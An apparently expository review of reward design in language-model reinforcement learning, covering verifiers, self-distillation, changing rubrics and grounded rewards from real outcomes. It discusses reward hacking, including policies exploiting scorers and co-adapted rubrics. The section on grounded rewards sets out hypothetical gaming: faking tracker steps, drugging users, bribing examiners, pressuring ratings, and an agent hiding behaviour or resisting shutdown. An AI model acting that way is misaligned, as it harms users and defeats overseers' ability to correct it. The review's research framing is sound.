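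The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned two versions of each copy on the same 43,500 problems, one with complete reasoning traces and the other with final solutions only. Each version went through reinforcement learning in three separate settings: with eight problems, with 70% of the answers wrong, and with majority voting.

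Training on traces produced more faithful reasoning, a longer period of rising reward and better results on new problems. The version trained on both traces and extra mathematical text did best under all three conditions: eight problems, majority voting and mostly wrong answers. Without the extra text, traces gave modest gains under the first two conditions but none under the third. Solutions without traces helped only a little, and only with the extra text when most answers were wrong. The ordinary instruction-trained Llama did not improve under any condition.

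This shows that the content of earlier training matters, but it doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause, since traces also teach a model to check its work and try alternatives. It also doesn't remove the need for data. The run with eight problems came after fine-tuning on 43,500 traces whose final answers had been checked, so most of the supervision took place in that earlier stage.

### One example and random rewards

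A year earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included this one.

Another problem that worked well on its own asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8, so training rewarded the less accurate answer. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it could already do nearly all of the calculation. It probably learned little, if any, mathematics from this reward.

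Wang and colleagues found that almost any problem in their collection could serve as the training problem, except those so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. For some problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the format of answers, and formatting also accounted for a large part of the gain from the full set. Training with a term that favors varied output, and no reward for correctness, raised the score by 27.4 points. But formatting does not explain the whole gain, since performance on new problems kept improving long after the model had mastered the training problem. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's reasoning about it had become multilingual gibberish, while its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

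*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. A random reward has $J = 0$, so on average it does not push the model toward right answers, and some other part of training or testing must explain the gain.

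One possible explanation is clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once it becomes 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. Random updates may therefore favor what the model already tends to write, which for this model includes solving problems in the style of program code.

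Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards gave stable improvement on them. Yet Gupta and Joshi also cite work that found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm, so the question remains open.

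Test leakage also weakens Rahman and colleagues' results for Qwen on MATH-500, including the 29.7-point gain. Their Llama experiment is less exposed to this problem, which is another reason to give it more weight. Different tests are needed to determine whether this kind of training adds any ability or only brings out what a model already has.

### Partial credit and written feedback

The simplest way to get more information from an attempt is partial credit. If a program has to pass ten tests, the number it passes can take 11 values, which carry up to 3.5 bits. Suppose eight programs pass 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 6 tests. A pass-or-fail reward gives every program zero, and the policy learns nothing. With partial credit, the last program has an advantage of +1.73, and training makes it more likely. However, the policy may learn to handle only the easy cases. Ord notes that a 32-bit reward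 could in theory convey 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

Written feedback can convey much more than a single mark. For example, an error message from a failed program may identify the line and the input that caused the failure. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the policy revise its answer when given a critique, then trains it to produce the better answer on the first attempt.

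Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid generating a second answer. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has the same model act as both student and teacher. The student writes a response $y$ to a question $x$, and the teacher reads the feedback $f$ and recalculates the probability of each token in the existing response. Each possible token $v$ at position $t$ gets its own advantage:

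$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of their examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the token that extends the range to $n$ a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.1. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. If the student gave the token that ends the range earlier a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives it 0.8, its advantage is +0.98. Tokens unrelated to the mistake get advantages near zero, whereas GRPO would penalize every token in the function equally.

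On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. Averaging the advantages over each response reduced SDPO's lead but did not eliminate it, so both the written feedback and the token-by-token scores contributed. On science and tool-use tasks, which had no written feedback, SDPO gave the teacher a successful attempt from the same group instead. Average accuracy on these tasks was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology.

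SDPO can also learn from a problem before the model first solves it. On programming problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. The method depends on a model that can use criticism, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out. SDPO improved small Qwen3 models only slightly and did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

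### A teacher that has read the solution

A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), shows the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback on the attempt. In the original experiments, OPSD matched or beat GRPO in mathematics using one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method's development.

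Later tests were less favorable. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems for 50 steps:

| Model | Accuracy before | After OPSD | After GRPO | GPU-hours, OPSD | GPU-hours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.7 | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 1.1 | 172 |
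| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 2.2 | 280 |

OPSD used far less compute, but it helped only the smallest model. Differences of this size are also hard to trust, because a competition such as AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by over three points. Robert and Qader cite gaps of up to 15 points between two runs of the same model. In another test, OPSD clearly harmed a 4-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 34.7% to 2.0% when OPSD followed fine-tuning on worked solutions.

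Li and colleagues then varied the information they gave the teacher. For Qwen3-1.7B, giving the teacher only the correct final answers raised accuracy from 34.0% to 39.9%, but giving it systematically wrong answers raised accuracy to 42.2%. When responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, giving the teacher the right solution lowered accuracy across five models by about a point, as did giving it a solution to an unrelated problem. As with random rewards, an improvement does not show that the model learned from the correct information.

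Robert and Qader explain why even a correct solution can do harm. A teacher model given the answer has no need to reconsider, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to avoid these words too, although it still has to search for the answer and would benefit from reconsidering. In one study they cite, this kind of guidance reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) identifies a different problem, in which the student keeps spreading its probability over more continuations because it cannot fully match a teacher that was given the answer. The paper reports consistent gains from making the teacher's guidance easier to learn and adjusting its strength during training.

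A more targeted option is a critique that copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, so the teacher should mostly leave the correct steps unchanged. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which this kind of critique beat a reference solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1. A separate model has to find the mistakes correctly and write the critiques.

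Developers also have to decide whether the teacher should change as the student improves. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the student reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training, and between 49.3% and 50.6% with teachers that changed slowly. When the teacher was always the current model, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

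## Revising the reward as the model changes

A reward that works well at the start of training can become less accurate or less informative later, because the policy changes while the scoring rule stays the same. Developers can update the scorer, its criteria or the judgments it is based on. The evidence that this helps is fairly good, but a changing reward can also fail in ways a fixed one cannot.

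### How a fixed reward goes stale

A better policy makes mistakes that are harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems and then judge the solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The factor $J$, the share of the learning signal that remains after a verifier's errors, cannot exceed this rejection rate, so it would be at most 0.68 for the weaker model's solutions and 0.17 for the stronger one's.

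Harder problems do not seem to be the reason, because the verifiers' success at catching incorrect solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. But they rejected a larger share of correct solutions when problems were harder, 0.6% in the easiest quarter and 49.0% in the hardest, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same study. As a policy improves and moves on to harder problems, verifiers may therefore accept more of its incorrect solutions and reject more of its correct ones.

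The fall from 68% to 17% is between two different models, not two stages of training one model, and ability may change less within a single training run. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. But they note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on stored responses understate the errors a policy can exploit.

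A scorer can also stop being useful while remaining accurate. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and all eight of the policy's responses to a prompt meet every one, each response scores 1, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Adding a sixth criterion of equal weight that only three responses meet leaves those three at 1 and lowers the other five to 5/6, or 0.833. The mean is then 0.896 and the standard deviation 0.081, which gives advantages of +1.29 for the three and −0.77 for the five.

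The advantages would be exactly the same if the sixth criterion had a tenth of the weight of the others, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A criterion about bullet points would change the policy as much as one about a dangerous drug interaction. Any criterion that separates the responses would restore a signal, but it is much harder to find one worth learning.

People's preferences can change too. A reward model fitted to choices from two years ago still rewards what annotators liked then, and testing it on those old choices cannot reveal the change. The experiments below do not address this problem, because they use stand-ins for human judges whose standards never change.

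### Fresh responses, same judgments

Developers can update the responses that the reward scores before they update the reward itself. In offline preference training, a method such as DPO trains the policy on stored pairs of responses. In online training, the current policy generates two responses, a preference model picks the better one, and the method trains the policy on that new pair.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss function. The online method's preference model learned from the same human comparisons that the offline method used directly, so neither method had more human judgments. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open chat, online training generally gave better responses at the same divergence from the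 starting model, and its best result was higher than the offline method's. Both methods eventually overoptimized. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, which makes the online advantage more convincing.

They then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider range nor the higher quality of online responses accounted for it, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training made the policy better at telling which of two stored responses people preferred, but worse at writing good ones. The most effective fix was to build the offline dataset from responses close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of online training.

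*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar result for preference training across languages. Training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, raised its scores by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while training on pairs of EuroLLM's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. In *LIONs* (2024), a model trained on 10,000 stored pairs and then 10,000 online pairs did about as well on chat benchmarks as one trained on 100,000 stored pairs.

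*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from comparisons of the base policy's responses can require exponentially more data than learning from comparisons of the current policy's responses. As the policy improves, it produces good responses more often, so each new batch of comparisons contains more of the distinctions it has not yet learned.

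Fresh responses, however, contain only what the policy already produces. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can reveal ranking errors that stored pairs miss but cannot teach behavior the policy almost never shows. *LIONs* similarly describes online pairs as unlikely to add new knowledge or skills.

Developers can approximate online training when it costs too much, as it can for agents that search the web. *OffSeeker* (2026) has the fine-tuned starting model attempt each research task several times, then pairs its two best attempts with its two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead reweights old comparisons to estimate the effect of training on the current policy's responses. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of responses that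 are absent from the old data.

None of these methods changes the reward, so the large benefit of online training is not evidence for a dynamic reward.

### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

The next step is to collect new judgments on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds with small models. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators, so the researchers could measure the true score throughout.

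After the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the policy's divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, including when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. This suggests that newer comparisons help even when there are no more of them. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as much data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, although combining them became more competitive when the reward models were larger.

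The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the old starting point and the latest policy improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model therefore may not repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged.

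DeepSeek made the opposite choices in its two rounds, using little older data and no restart, but scores still rose. The results are compatible if DeepSeek's policy had not yet overoptimized when the second round began. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters and a very weak KL penalty, which let it drift far beyond the divergence budgets discussed earlier. Most of their improvement came within three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

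### A critic trained alongside the policy

A numerical reward does not specify what the policy should change, so some methods add a critic, a second model that writes comments on each attempt. Like other feedback, these comments can become outdated as the policy changes. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failed attempt at early, middle and late stages of training. The common causes changed substantially between stages on shopping and search tasks, but less on household and science tasks, where some errors persisted.

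Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the policy together. The policy attempts a task and gets a score $s_o$ from the task's own scoring rule. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight separate comments, and the policy tries again with each comment in its prompt. GRPO compares the eight new scores to update the policy. The critic's reward for a comment that leads to a new score $s_r$ is

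$$r_c = \ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}$$

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of ln(1.00/0.95) = 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.29. With a plain difference in scores, both improvements would earn the same reward. The formula therefore encourages the critic to find the small remaining faults in good attempts.

The results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters were as follows:

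| Task | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Questions requiring search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

On average, the frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic, almost entirely because of the science tasks. The comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness, because the researchers seem, from their description, to have frozen the critic before any training, so it also never learned to write useful comments for these tasks. Freezing a trained critic halfway through training would separate the two causes.

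ECHO changes only the critic's advice, not the tasks' scoring rules, so it is also not strictly a dynamic reward. The fixed rules protect it from some of the problems described below. For example, the critic earns nothing for a comment that sounds insightful unless the next attempt scores higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scoring rule is flawed, the critic and the policy will both learn to exploit it.

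### Rubrics that change during training

For writing or medical advice, the rubric is the scoring rule, so changing its criteria changes the reward. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria at every training step. It uses one base model with two small sets of added parameters, one for writing answers and one for writing rubrics. The model writes several answers and several rubrics for each prompt, and a separate judge scores every answer by every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

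The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts. The first is the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives the answers, which favors criteria that distinguish between answers. The second measures how different the criteria are from one another. The third measures how similar the rubric is to a reference rubric prepared in advance. The fourth is how much the policy's answers improve, as measured by the reference rubric, after the policy revises them using the new rubric.

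A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model earned 27.8% of the available points on the hard part of HealthBench when trained on the fixed reference rubrics, and 36.6% when trained with EvoRubrics. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 38.3% and 42.3%. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used the same judge for training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. When they left the rubric writer untrained, the score fell between those of the fixed rubrics and the full method, so part of the gain came from using rubrics written by the same base model.

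In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should revise a rubric only when it stops working. They first examined a method that alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. This regular revision did not keep the reward informative. In 27% to 32% of response groups over the first 800 steps, and in 44% at step 1,000, every response received the same reward. Some of the rubrics had also become malformed.

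Their method, RACE, sorts the groups by how much their rewards and responses differ. Groups with clearly different rewards train the policy. If both the rewards and the responses are nearly alike, the rubric is not at fault, and the program skips the group. If the rewards are nearly equal but the responses differ, the program saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as an example of a failed rubric. When too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, the model stops training as a policy and trains as a rubric writer on the saved pairs. It switches back when its rubrics stop improving.

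RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.1 to 71.1 for four kinds of fixed rubric and 71.3 for the fixed schedule. The benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning and factual knowledge, so the result does not depend on how a rubric judge scores answers. But without the step that keeps uninformative groups out of policy training, the average fell to 70.8, within the range for fixed rubrics. The gain therefore does not come from renewing the rubric alone, and developers could use a similar filter with a fixed rubric.

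RACE's training of the rubric writer also has a weakness. It rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between the two saved responses while keeping the old rubric's ranking of them. The program saved the pair because the old rubric could hardly tell the responses apart, so that ranking may be close to arbitrary.

The most ambitious of these methods, *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), treats the criteria, the way of scoring each one and the rule for combining the scores as a single system that can change. *EvoRS* illustrates why with the example of a response that contains invented statistics. A new criterion about evidence may lower the response's average score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty would lower it sharply.

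Every five training steps, a language-model agent examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault in the scoring system and proposes several limited repairs. The program scores the same stored responses with the current system and with each repaired version. It adopts a repair that fixes the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound, and otherwise keeps the current system. The agent never scores responses itself, so the reward stays constant between revisions.

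The table compares the three methods with fixed rubrics. Where it gives a range, the researchers tested more than one kind of fixed rubric.

| Method and policy size | Test | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics, 4 billion | HealthBench, hard part | 22.5 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| EvoRubrics, 4 billion | FollowBench, all instructions met | 47.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 |
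| RACE, 8 billion | Average of eight benchmarks | Not reported | 70.1–71.1 | 73.0 |
| EvoRS, 4 billion | WritingBench | 54.9 | 56.3–56.5 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, 4 billion | CoSER, role-playing | 60.9 | 59.9–60.0 | 65.7 |

The EvoRS scores are averages from three judges that took no part in training. Fixed rubrics made the policy slightly worse at role-playing, while EvoRS improved it by almost five points. For writing, EvoRS beat the best fixed rubric by only half a point, but it reduced cheating. The researchers measured cheating by patterns they had defined in advance and hidden from the agent. These patterns appeared in 7.7% of writing responses before training, 13.8% to 14.7% after training on fixed rubrics, and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

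Li and colleagues also started a new run with the final scoring system from EvoRS and kept it fixed throughout. The role-playing score was 60.6, compared with 65.7 for the full method, so the advantage of EvoRS did not come simply from finding a better reward. The final scoring system apparently suited the late policy but not the early one.

### Shared shortcuts and moving targets

The main objection to training a scorer and a policy together is that they may converge on the same errors. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

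Suppose half of a policy's medical answers include a safety warning. A rubric that checks only for a warning scores half the answers 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible, so this rubric is ideal for a model rewarded for writing rubrics that separate answers. Once the policy learns to include a warning every time, the rubric no longer separates its answers, and the rubric-writing model can require a longer warning. Both models earn rewards at every stage, even if the medical advice doesn't improve.

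Ding and colleagues' version without reference rubrics shows signs of this. It rewarded the rubric writer for separating answers, varying its criteria and producing revisions that scored better under its own rubric. The policy's score rose from 22.5% to 34.0% on HealthBench but fell from 47.8% to 34.5% on FollowBench and from 56.0% to 41.7% on RaR-Medicine, another medical test. The researchers found that the rubrics had drifted toward safety, which the medical training data emphasize. They consider the HealthBench result evidence that the two models can supply each other with a useful signal, but the losses on the other two tests show that the improvement was narrow.

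*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, compares the problem with generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If half the images are real, the best possible discriminator gives odds of $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_q(x)$ that image $x$ is real, where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_q(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated images. Once the generator matches the real distribution, these odds are 1 for every image, and the discriminator provides no information. The paper concludes that developers should not put a generator in the same training loop as a learned scorer that sees only the appearance of an output.

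This conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The second network in such a system at least keeps comparing generated images with real ones, and a rubric writer can similarly be anchored to human judgments. DeepSeek's proof grader was anchored to mathematicians' marks, and retraining it alongside the policy worked well. The danger is greatest when nothing outside the loop constrains either the scorer or the policy.

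Changing the reward can also destabilize training, and changing it more often does not make it better. In the self-distillation experiments described earlier, training broke down when the teacher was always the current model, but frozen and slowly changing teachers worked well. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a method that trained the policy and the rubric writer jointly averaged 68.6, below all four kinds of fixed rubric.

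Revising the reward also makes progress harder to measure. In the earlier example, adding the sixth criterion lowered the average reward from 1.00 to 0.90 although no response had changed. An easier rubric would likewise raise the average without any change in the responses. Developers therefore cannot compare rewards from before and after a revision, and a rising average may reflect a better policy or a more lenient scorer.

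### Safeguards and cost

The simplest protection is a fixed set of human-labeled comparisons that developers never use for training. Each new scorer should agree with these labels at least as often as the last one did. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about four points, so the set can reveal a fall to 70% but not a fall to 78%. Developers who repeatedly use the same set to choose between revisions gradually fit the scorer to it, so they should keep a second set for final tests.

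An unchanging set can miss the scorer's errors on the current policy's responses, because it contains only responses from older policies. As with a verifier, developers also need people to label a small sample of the current policy's responses in each round. If the scorer stays accurate on the old set but is less accurate on the new sample, it may be out of date. The new pairs may instead be closer in quality and harder for anyone to judge, which developers can check by measuring how often two people agree on them. To track the policy, developers can ask people to compare its responses with those of one earlier version, using the same prompts each time.

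*Phantom Evidence* recommends negative controls, which are inputs known to be worthless. For a scorer of medical answers, these could be fluent answers to a different question. If a revised scorer gives them higher marks than the previous version did, the revision has made the scorer easier to fool. The paper warns that the controls also stop working if training optimizes against them, so they too must stay out of the training loop.

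Other safeguards limit the revisions themselves. EvoRS tests all proposed changes on the same stored responses and can reject every proposal. Its role-playing score fell by 1.8 points without the option to reject, and by 3.2 without comparing proposals. Wolf and colleagues' results favor keeping all old comparisons and restarting the policy from its original version. A reference rubric written by people can keep new criteria from drifting, but the new criteria then also miss whatever its writers left out.

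Whether revising the reward is worthwhile depends on what has gone wrong. A correct answer key remains correct as the model changes, so when a policy solves every problem in a set, developers need harder problems rather than a new reward. If a rubric gives equal scores to nearly identical responses, new criteria will mostly reward trivial differences, and more varied responses would help more. In preference training, generating new responses and scoring them with the existing reward provides much of the benefit of revising it, without new human labels.

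New judgments are most useful when the reward keeps rising but people's ratings of current responses do not, or when clearly different responses all receive top scores. A few rounds may be enough, since most of the gain in Wolf and colleagues' experiment came in the first three. If developers cannot collect even a small sample of human labels each round, a fixed reward with a tight limit on divergence and early stopping is safer, because they could not tell whether a revised scorer had improved or had drifted along with the policy.

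## Taking the reward from users and real outcomes

Reward models, rubrics and proof graders all score a response from its text, before anyone has acted on it. Developers can instead base the reward on what happens next, such as whether a programmer keeps the suggested code or a patient sleeps better. These rewards can carry information that no judge has, but they arrive late, and a policy can exploit them too.

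### The case for measured consequences

The best-known argument for such rewards is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They call the usual reward "human prejudgement" because an expert judges advice without seeing its effects. If an unfamiliar exercise plan would work better than the standard one but the expert marks it down, training teaches the policy to avoid it. Human judgment therefore limits what the policy can discover.

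Their alternative is a grounded reward, calculated from signals that arise in the environment, such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a new material. People can also supply these signals by reporting consequences, as when a patient says that a headache has gone. A doctor's opinion of the prescription would be a prejudgment, because it doesn't measure the prescription's effect.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue that a model trained to match expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

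Human ratings do limit what a model can learn, but the limit depends on what raters can recognize, which is often more than they can produce. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, people mostly preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, although the reward came entirely from human judgment. AlphaProof is better evidence for learning from a model's own attempts than for taking rewards from the outside world. A proof checker responds quickly and as often as needed, unlike a drug trial. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experiments take time, and suggest that this may usefully slow AI self-improvement.

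### A health goal as a formula

No single measurement matches a goal such as "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton propose a reward function, itself a neural network, that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For fitness, they suggest heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. A simple invented version is

$$R_w = w_1 h + w_2 s + w_3 k$$

where, after a month, $h$ is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, $s$ is the extra sleep in hours per night, and $k$ is the extra steps per day in thousands. The weights $w$ determine how much each one counts.

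| Plan | $h$ | $s$ | $k$ | Reward with weights 1, 2, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 6, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Very hard exercise | 3 | −0.5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

With the first set of weights, the policy learns to recommend very hard exercise. The user is exhausted and reports low satisfaction, so the system shifts weight from steps to sleep, and the moderate plan now earns more. This gives two levels of optimization:

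$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi_w)\big], \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_w\big]$$

At the lower level, the policy $\pi_w$ maximizes the measured reward. At the upper level, the system chooses the weights that lead to the highest reported satisfaction, $U$, which makes the reward dynamic in the strict sense. The measurements arrive every day and the user gives a rating only occasionally, so a little human feedback can direct a great deal of learning.

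### The measurements can be gamed too

Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), objects that a grounded reward is still a proxy. A policy could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. In the formula above, 30,000 false steps a day would add 15 points even with the lower weight, while the best honest plan earns 6. Setting the weight on steps to zero removes that incentive, but the policy could then increase measured sleep by drugging the user. Similarly, a policy rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

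Byrnes thinks the upper level does not solve this, because it only chooses among rewards built from the same measurements. If every combination of those measurements rewards some dangerous behavior, choosing between them more carefully does not help. Reported satisfaction has the same weakness, since the policy could pressure the user into giving a high rating.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as its effects appear, just as they change a target when they see others gaming it. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes agrees that developers can train a system, see what goes wrong and repair the reward, and expects this to keep working for some time. The main difficulty is that an agent good enough at planning to foresee the repair might hide its behavior or make itself hard to switch off. Rewarding only short-term results would weaken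 its motive to do so, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Nobody has tested either position on an agent of that kind. Studies of current systems can answer the narrower question of whether developers notice a faulty reward in time to fix it.

### Could simulated tasks be enough?

A rival view is that models don't need to learn from the real world after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) describes this as the leading laboratories' main research bet, although Patel does not share the view. In this view, a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments acquires general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague assignment. The training is inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. If the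 model can then keep months of work in its context (the text available to it while responding), it can learn each job there without changing its parameters.

Patel replies that developers must be able to repeat a task thousands of times from the same starting point, as well as check the result. A thousand copies of a coding agent can each attempt the same repair in an identical copy of the software, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, and Patel expects this to work eventually, but they cannot build an imitation of a court, a market or an election that responds as the real one would. Real results may also take months or years to arrive.

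Small differences between strategies are hard to detect from real outcomes. A developer needs about 1,600 cases per strategy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a legal strategy that wins 55% of cases and one that wins 50%. That is a modest batch in a simulator, but a large number of real cases. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, and a real case can't be repeated that way. If it compared different cases instead, the results would reflect the difficulty of each case as well as the quality of the argument.

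This is as much a problem for Silver and Sutton as for the laboratories. A grounded reward for running a business may measure success very well and still provide almost nothing to learn from. Patel suggests two ways for a model to learn more from each experience. The first is self-distillation, in which the model learns to act without its notes as it did with them. The second, which he considers much more speculative, is to have the model build its own simulations and practice in them. He also treats the laboratories' bet as an open empirical question that depends on how well training on checkable tasks transfers to open-ended work.

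### Learning from accepted code

Live training is easiest when millions of people do nearly the same thing and respond within seconds. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has such a product in Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), describe the company's method. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

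$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so suggesting pays only when $p$ is above 25%. This is the same arithmetic as the reward for "I don't know" described earlier, with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

Cursor releases a new version of its model, collects users' reactions to it and updates the model again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

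Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, after running tests to catch any loss of ability. In an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups of users, agent edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the company gives no margins of error.

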